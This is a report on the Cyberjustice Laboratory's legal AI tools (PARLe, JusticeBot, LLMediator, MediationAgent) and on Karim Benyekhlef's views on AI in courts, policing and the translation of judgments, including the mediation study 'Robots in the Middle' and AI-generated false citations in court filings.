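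Nicolas Vermeys, the Laboratory's deputy director, told the British visitor he had learned from these services that online settlement works best before a lawsuit or at the end of one. He said the worst time is just after people have filed their documents and paid their fees, which is when an earlier Québec pilot had offered it. He also preferred PARLe's forms to the written exchanges of the Dutch service Rechtwijzer because forms give a dispute more structure. The visitor thought both claims needed testing.

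PARLe's business model has moved away from the free software that Benyekhlef described in 2011. In 2023 the Office de la protection du consommateur signed a $395,089 contract with a Montréal company, BVC-Groupe Cyberjustice inc., to move the service to a second version. In February 2026 the Office agreed to pay the same company $259,640 for a licence and support. The company's relationship with the Laboratory is unclear. The federal government also gave a Montréal firm $353,050 in 2023–2024 to add AI to the platform, according to National Research Council Canada's *PARLe*.

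### JusticeBot

PARLe is designed for people who already know roughly what they are entitled to, and JusticeBot helps people find that out. JusticeBot users answer simple questions about a dispute and receive legal information, summaries of similar cases and possible next steps. Hannes Westermann led the research as a doctoral student at the Université de Montréal, and *JusticeBot* (2023) describes the method and the tool's first public version, which covers housing.

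For example, if a tenant is four weeks behind on the rent and the landlord threatens to end the lease, JusticeBot would ask how late the rent is and whether the tenant often pays late. The answers matter because Québec's Civil Code lets a landlord ask the housing tribunal to end a lease when the rent is more than three weeks overdue, or when frequent late payment causes the landlord serious harm. The tool would then show the tenant the rule and how the tribunal decided similar cases. The tenant could pay the rent, interest and costs before the tribunal rules, which normally keeps the lease in force.

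The tool provides information and leaves the decision to the user, partly because only lawyers and notaries may give legal advice in Québec. Its fixed questions also make it more predictable than a general chatbot, because lawyers can check each path in advance. But someone has to build a new path for every legal problem.

The Laboratory developed JusticeBot with Québec's housing tribunal and a legal aid office, using a provincial grant. Its launch date is uncertain. The Laboratory's publication *JusticeBot* gives 20 July 2020 but uses a name the tribunal adopted only at the end of that August. In October 2020, the Laboratory announced the grant to deploy the tool, so the launch was probably in 2021.

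It is also unclear how many people use JusticeBot today, or whether it helps them settle their disputes. The Laboratory's project sheets for summer 2026, which begin with *LLMediator*, list a study of JusticeBot's effect on access to justice as a long-term goal. More immediate plans included producing an English and French version and adding to the public version a feature that Westermann and a colleague had already built. The feature takes users to the right question from a description in their own words.

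### LLMediator and the "Robots in the Middle" study

LLMediator is an experimental platform for online mediation, introduced in *LLMediator* (2023) by Westermann, Jaromír Šavelka and Benyekhlef. It is built on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write documents. Two parties and a mediator exchange messages on a shared page. The software can detect an inflammatory message and suggest a calmer wording, summarise the discussion, and draft a message for the mediator to edit. An experimental feature lets it reply to the parties by itself.

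*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann et al., 2024), which Benyekhlef co-wrote with six others, tested how well an LLM could act as a mediator. Because real mediations are confidential, the team invented 50 disputes about matters such as undelivered parcels, noise and land, each with two messages from each side. Some disputes were angry, some were confused or complicated, and others were deadlocked or depended on conflicting evidence.

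The test had two stages. First, a member of the team and the model GPT-4o each read the dispute and chose one to three interventions from a list of 13 in a federal Department of Justice guide. The list included encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break and proposing a solution. Second, both wrote a message to the parties. The model had to use the interventions the human had chosen, so that this stage compared only the writing. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

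| | Model better | About the same | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of intervention | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Written message | 60% | 24% | 16% |

According to the study's summary, the model was as good as or better than the humans in 62% of cases when choosing an intervention and in 84% when writing the message. Its lead in choosing interventions was small, since by the same measure the humans were as good as or better than the model in 56% of cases. The model did clearly better on the messages, which evaluators found smoother and clearer than the humans' messages. The human writers more often misunderstood the dispute or took sides. The team found no invented facts or harmful statements in the model's messages.

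One of the disputes shows how hard it is to judge the quality of a mediator's message. A person asks another to delete a photograph of them from social media, and the other refuses and mocks them. The human mediator wrote that keeping the picture up without consent was illegal and that it had to be removed. The model suggested posting a different picture that both people found funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, which suits a mediator's neutral role. But if the first person had a legal right to have the photograph removed, the compromise could leave them worse off than a plain statement of that right.

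The study also compared the model with a low human standard. The people who wrote and judged the messages had no training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, which may have favoured the model's fluent prose. Tan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the study cannot show how the model compares with trained mediators.

Because nobody in an invented dispute has anything to lose, such disputes also cannot show whether real parties would trust the software, lie to it or accept its suggestions, or whether a settlement would be fair and last. The researchers had decided in advance when the mediator should step in, although choosing that moment is part of a mediator's skill. The exchanges also stopped after the mediator's message.

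### Work in 2026

Benyekhlef now leads a project on whether an LLM can mediate more complex cases. IVADO (2026), a Montréal AI research consortium, awarded the project $100,000. His co-investigators are Vermeys, Laurence Marquis of the Université de Sherbrooke and Westermann, now at Maastricht University.

The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *LLMediator Receives Major Funding to Transform Online Mediation* (2026) sets out three tasks. The team will build a larger collection of test disputes that includes photographs, recordings and receipts. It will add a tool that finds the points on which the parties agree, such as an amount and a deadline, and drafts a formal agreement. It will also develop an AI mediator that carries proposals between parties who are not online at the same time.

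The Laboratory also planned to add a fact-finding module to LLMediator in summer 2026. The module would arrange both sides' accounts in a single timeline, point out gaps and contradictions, and request missing evidence. It would give the software more influence over the dispute than suggesting polite wording does, because a mistake in the timeline could mislead the mediator and both parties. The Laboratory planned to test the module on simulated disputes before trying it with mediators on real or nearly real cases.

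MediationAgent, an AI mediator, goes further by conducting the discussion itself, without a human mediator. It talks to one party, identifies what they want and explores possible solutions, then moves to the other. Between conversations it can look up the law, draft documents and plan its next step. The Laboratory is building it on commercial tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The goal for summer 2026 was a first prototype that could complete a mediation between two simulated parties. A pilot with the Bar or an online dispute service would come later.

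Such a mediator would hear things in private that one side does not want the other to know. A human mediator in this position has to decide what to pass on and avoid favouring whoever argues better. "Robots in the Middle" did not test these skills, because both parties in its disputes could read every message.

In another project on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's list for summer 2026, researchers are studying how to detect AI-generated or AI-altered images that a party might offer as evidence. They are comparing how well people and AI spot such images, and are considering how to present the results to judges and lawyers. They have finished their first experiments and plan a guide for a legal audience.

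Three related projects concern virtual reality, which replaces what a user sees, and augmented reality, which adds to it. VIRAJ, whose French name means "virtualisation and augmentation of justice", is mainly a legal and social study. Its researchers are drafting guidelines on what these technologies are for, when courts might properly use them and how to evaluate them. For example, a judge could walk through a virtual reconstruction of an accident, but it might make one side's version seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

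SCAENA, the technical part of VIRAJ, is a three-dimensional copy of the Laboratory's courtroom that people can enter with a headset or an ordinary computer. The Laboratory planned to use it at its 2026 summer school for a mock trial in which participants examine a scene in virtual reality. Justice Simulator would add AI-generated participants to the virtual courtroom to train law students, but the Laboratory has not yet decided whether to build it.

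In December 2025 the Laboratory and its partners held a conference on these technologies at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. Benyekhlef was one of the opening speakers, according to the proceedings from IERDJ (2026), a French law and justice research institute. The workshops covered preparing victims and witnesses, presenting virtual reconstructions as evidence, holding hearings in virtual reality, and using augmented reality in restorative justice, where offenders face the consequences of what they did.

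## Public views on AI in courts and public authority

Although the Laboratory builds AI tools, Benyekhlef has been wary of AI in his public statements. He supports using it to tell people their rights but objects when courts or police rely on systems that they cannot check or control.

### Telling people their rights

Benyekhlef bases his case for AI on access to justice, since tenants cannot use a right they have never heard of. The Cyberjustice Laboratory calls access to law and justice the foundation of the rule of law. Early in the ACT project, an article in The Lawyer's Daily, listed in the Laboratory's *In the medias*, also described the project in terms of access to justice. Benyekhlef's work for the 3IA chair in France should produce a method for keeping AI useful, transparent and consistent with fundamental rights.

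Benyekhlef does not trust every kind of AI with this task. He and his doctoral students compared JusticeBot with a generative model similar to ChatGPT, and the model made up articles of the Civil Code of Québec, an error that JusticeBot's fixed text rules out. He described the test in a 2024 CBA National article, *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*. The article does not name the other model or give the number of questions, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

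The Laboratory now wants to combine the two approaches. Its project sheets for summer 2026 open with *LLMediator* and include a prototype chatbot to help JusticeBot users find the right set of questions, and a tool that drafts new sets of questions. The drafting tool could make covering a new legal problem much quicker, but could also bring back invented law if nobody checks its drafts. The chatbot is less risky because users would still read rules that people had written.

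### *AI and Law*

In his introduction to *AI and Law*, Benyekhlef (2021) considered why technology has so much authority in public debate. He edited the book and wrote no other chapter in it. The book came out of two academic events, one on the criticism of technology and one on the legal implications of AI.

Benyekhlef argued that when a society gives technology high status and credits it with almost magical power, that belief affects how people understand law and how they write and apply rules. For example, officials who believe that software measures risk objectively might replace a statutory requirement for a judge's reasons with one for a risk score, a problem that better software would not fix.

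The other chapters mix criticism with technical work. François Jarrige traces the history of technology criticism, and Amy Schmitz covers the dangers of digitising due process. Westermann writes about automating reasoning from earlier judgments, while Erlis Themeli and Stefan Philipsen assess the use of AI as the court in civil cases. According to the publisher, Éditions Thémis, the contributors recognise AI's "formidable potential" but examine its bias, false positives, lack of transparency and threats to privacy.

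Benyekhlef's argument is hard to test because it concerns a general belief. Evidence for it would have to come from particular laws or institutions that changed because people trusted technology too much. His work on policing comes closer to providing such evidence.

### Predictive policing

*Rapport du Canada sur l'intelligence artificielle et l'administration de la justice* (2022), by Benyekhlef and Gabriel Lefebvre, examines AI in Canadian criminal justice. Lefebvre was a research officer at the Laboratory and a doctoral student at McGill. They wrote the report for a congress of the International Association of Penal Law, following the association's questionnaire. The association's journal published the part on police in January 2024 as "Predictive Policing in Canada".

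They began by criticising the term "predictive policing", which repeats a commercial promise that statistics can foresee crime. In their view, the software only processes facts that can be counted and suggests places, times or people at risk. Understanding why and how crimes happen still requires human interpretation and experience. They noted that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had avoided the same problem in 2020 by using the term "algorithmic policing".

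Police wanted to prevent crimes long before they had AI. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre traced this to reforms that began in the 1990s and sped up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The public wanted measurable results while budgets were shrinking, so police turned to collecting and analysing intelligence. AI appealed to them because it seemed to provide the measurements and save money. Benyekhlef and Lefebvre argued that security also means social peace, which nobody can express as a rate of return. They feared that prevention would draw police attention to innocent but socially vulnerable people.

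The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Professor Karim Benyekhlef and Mr. Gabriel Lefebvre sign the article* (2024) says the article covers Canadian police use of algorithms, AI and facial recognition. Use did not yet appear widespread, but police clearly wanted more of it. The 2022 report also goes beyond policing to cover tools that predict reoffending, which could affect bail, sentencing and parole, and software that sorts images of sexual abuse or analyses DNA evidence.

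Benyekhlef and Lefebvre raised several legal objections to predictive policing:

- **Privacy and accuracy.** The tools need personal information, and their results can only be reliable if that information is correct. Benyekhlef knew this area well and had published a privacy casebook with Pierre-Luc Déziel in 2018.
- **Equality.** Software can encode existing discrimination and spread it. If police have patrolled one neighbourhood heavily, their records will show more offences there, and the software may send even more patrols.
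- **Arbitrary detention.** A risk score can place a whole group under suspicion without any evidence against a particular person.
- **Transparency.** An accused person cannot properly challenge a tool whose workings are secret, which weakens the right to a full defence.

They responded by examining Canada's newest rules and older legal principles that could govern algorithmic policing tools. Citizen Lab had gone further and called for a moratorium, according to CBA National's *Algorithmic policing in Canada*. Much of the evidence of harm came from the United States, because Canadian police had used the tools less. The objections were therefore partly warnings about what could happen in Canada, and a regulator would need to check them against how police use the tools now. The Laboratory and the LexUM Chair returned to the subject in 2025 with a workshop on whether algorithms could help police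 work.

### Translating Supreme Court judgments

The Supreme Court of Canada issued more than 6,000 judgments between 1877 and 1970 that it has not translated into French. In June 2024 the Commissioner of Official Languages told the Court, for the second time in three years, to translate them. Chief Justice Richard Wagner refused. He said the work would take about a hundred translators ten years, cost $10–20 million and be of little use, although he thought AI might help.

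Benyekhlef opposed leaving the translation of judgments to machines. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Perspective of Prof. Karim Benyekhlef* (2024) publicised his comments that September. He told CBA National that AI was fine for translating the instructions for an IKEA table, but that automated tools could not yet translate judgments on their own because they make mistakes. A judgment has to explain the legal reasons for its result, and in his words, "Law is an art of subtlety in words." The Court's registrar had also tried machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies.

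Karine McLaren, a law professor at the Université de Moncton, was more willing to adopt the technology. She said lawyers had to adapt to AI or risk being left behind, but she too thought it was far too soon to trust it without human review, so the two differed mostly in emphasis.

The stronger opposing argument is that a flawed translation may be better than none. Étienne-Alexis Boucher, director of Droits collectifs Québec, the group that complained to the commissioner, pointed out that some of the old judgments still matter. One is *Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, a 1959 ruling against a Québec premier who had a restaurant owner's liquor licence cancelled. The Québec Bar thought translations would improve access to justice, which is also Benyekhlef's reason for building JusticeBot. Benyekhlef commented on the method and did not say whether the Court should translate the judgments at all.

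A trial at the federal courts supports his insistence on human review. The Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives liées à l'intelligence artificielle (l'IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*, a 2026 directory of AI projects in Canadian courts, describes how the courts' administrative service tested three commercial translation tools from March to August 2024. Specialists in legal language graded translations of 62 decisions from 13 areas of law, in both directions. The service now uses one of the tools, and a specialist revises every decision. The directory does not give the scores or the time saved, so the cost of translating 6,000 judgments this way is hard to estimate.

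Wagner also objected that translations of the old judgments could never be official because the judges who wrote the originals are dead. That would also be true of human translations. The Court later decided to translate certain "significant" older judgments, as reported in CBA National's *Translation turmoil at the Supreme Court*.

### The December 2025 speech

In a video speech to the Cyberjustice Europe conference in Strasbourg on 3 December 2025, Benyekhlef set out his views on who should control court technology. The speech appears in the conference proceedings, *Réalités virtuelles et augmentées dans la justice*, from the Institut Robert Badinter (formerly IERDJ). He spoke about virtual and augmented reality and mentioned AI mainly to complain that it took up all the attention, but most of his reasoning also applies to AI.

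Benyekhlef thought it would be unwise to treat virtual reality as a gadget, because it changes how users perceive space and other people's presence, and it can alter memory. He cited the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein on printing, whose consequences are still hard to measure six centuries after Gutenberg. He therefore thought lawyers should study immersive technologies before the technologies change how courts work.

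Benyekhlef wanted lawyers to work closely with engineers but not to hand them legal questions. He took this point from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who had made it about generative AI. In this view, lawyers should test technology against the requirements of law, never the reverse. For a hearing in virtual reality, this means asking first whether each side can still challenge the evidence. A team that started with the headset might instead ask which parts of the hearing to drop so that the headset works.

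Benyekhlef said the Laboratory builds prototypes so that researchers can observe their effects on court procedure and separate the worthwhile uses from those that courts should reject. Fredric Lederer, who runs an experimental courtroom at William & Mary in the United States, told the same conference that part of his job was to make mistakes so that real courts could avoid them. This is a good reason to build prototypes, but Benyekhlef did not name any use that the Laboratory had rejected because of its experiments.

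Technology enthusiasts often say that whoever controls the standards controls the market. Benyekhlef added that whoever controls the market imposes their values, even when they claim to have none. He asked whether anyone could seriously imagine a justice system that depended on immersive technologies designed for commercial purposes and outside its control. He said the organisation of justice, its rules and the protection of fundamental rights should stay with the sovereign.

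The argument is weakest in moving from market power to values, because he gave no example of a company imposing its values on a court. Hanne Juncher, a Council of Europe official who spoke before him, described a more concrete problem. A fair trial may require letting a party challenge an AI system's errors and scientific validity, but trade secrets and intellectual property can prevent anyone from examining a private system. This could harm a defendant even if the company had no political aims.

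"The sovereign" also leaves open whether the government or judges should control a court's computer systems. Benyekhlef's first book was about protecting judges from the government, and computers were one of his examples of what *Valente* left outside judges' control. If a court replaced a company's system with one run by the justice ministry, it would depend less on the company and more on the government, which is a party to many cases. His 2006 recommendation that the judiciary manage its own administration suggests that he would want judges in charge, but he did not say so in Strasbourg.

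Benyekhlef summed up the choice with an idea from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who called technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. On this view, the benefit and the harm often come from the same property, so it may be impossible to keep one and remove the other. For example, the vividness that makes a virtual reconstruction useful could also make something that never happened more convincing than the legal evidence.

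A court has to judge each use separately because the image does not show which uses are remedies. The Canadian Judicial Council has done something similar for AI. Vernier (2026) reported in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the council updated its guidelines for judges in October 2026 to cover permitted, limited and forbidden uses. The council also published a guide to spotting deepfakes in evidence.

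### Commercial AI in the Laboratory's own projects

By summer 2026 the Laboratory was building MediationAgent with two commercial Anthropic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and an open-source agent, OpenClaw. In another project, Justice Simulator, it was studying whether local computing could replace OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Google Gemini. One option was a supercomputer at the Université libre de Bruxelles. The *LLMediator* project sheets list "sovereign" language models as a long-term goal for sensitive uses of JusticeBot.

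So far, none of this contradicts the speech. Benyekhlef objected to courts depending on commercial technology, and no court depends on MediationAgent, whose first prototype was for simulated parties. Testing a commercial product is also a reasonable way to learn whether it meets legal requirements. The interest in local computing follows from his concern about control.

A conflict would arise if the Laboratory tested MediationAgent with the Bar or an online dispute service, as it plans to. Real people would then tell the software things in confidence, and Anthropic could change or withdraw the product they were using. Judges already worry about confidentiality. In *R. v. Pryde*, a case about translating judgments, Judge Dennis Galiatsatos called it alarming to entrust a sensitive draft judgment to software or AI before its release. Changing suppliers after a pilot could also be expensive,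 so a supplier chosen for convenience at the prototype stage might become permanent.

Local computing would solve only part of the problem. It could keep confidential files away from an outside company and let a court keep using the same version of a model. But a company that had trained the model would still have chosen the data and shaped the answers. A supercomputer in Brussels would also be outside a Québec court's control.

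In autumn 2025, the Superior Court of Québec began a trial of specialised chatbots with some 20 judges (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). To reduce the risk of invented information, the chatbots draw on a fixed set of reliable legal sources and have a limited ability to summarise. The Comité d'action reports that they refuse to make a decision or write a judgment, but Millán lists draft judgments among the tasks they help with. The court set legal limits before it chose what the tool would do, as Benyekhlef recommends. The directory does not name the chatbots' supplier, so it is unclear how far the court depends on a commercial company.

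### The chief justice's warning

Benyekhlef hopes that AI will help people who have no lawyer, and many of them already use it. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, August 2026) summarises an interview that Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Québec, gave to Canadian Lawyer. She said that with AI, many people without lawyers now file documents that are clearer, better organised and closer to what courts expect, which she called a real benefit for them and for judges.

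Paquette and her colleagues see more citations of judgments that do not exist, and more polished arguments with little substance. Judges and their researchers may have to check every authority in a document. She considers a false citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. AI has also made documents so easy to produce that files have become much longer.

The problem could affect a large part of the court's work. In 65% of active family law cases in 2024–2025, at least one party had no lawyer at some point, according to Statistics Canada figures that Vernier cites. Most of the decisions that mention AI-generated false citations involve people without lawyers. But those decisions include only the false citations that judges noticed and wrote about, and Paquette gave no error rate.

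Her warning supports Benyekhlef's distinction between general chatbots and tools such as JusticeBot. It also complicates his case for AI, because access to justice includes being heard without excessive delay, and a tool that saves one person time can slow the court down for everyone else. But a chief justice mostly sees the disputes that reach court. If a tenant learns the rule from JusticeBot and pays the rent, no judge will hear about it. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to follow people from their first question to the end of the dispute, whether or not they went to court.

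### AI legislation and wider risks

Benyekhlef has made no known public statement for or against a particular Canadian or Québec AI bill, although one may exist. The Cyberjustice Laboratory has published an inventory of AI bills in American states, and his work at Université Côte d'Azur includes using technology to enforce rules on AI, but neither shows which laws he would support. His views on wider AI risks, such as people losing control of very capable systems, are also unknown.
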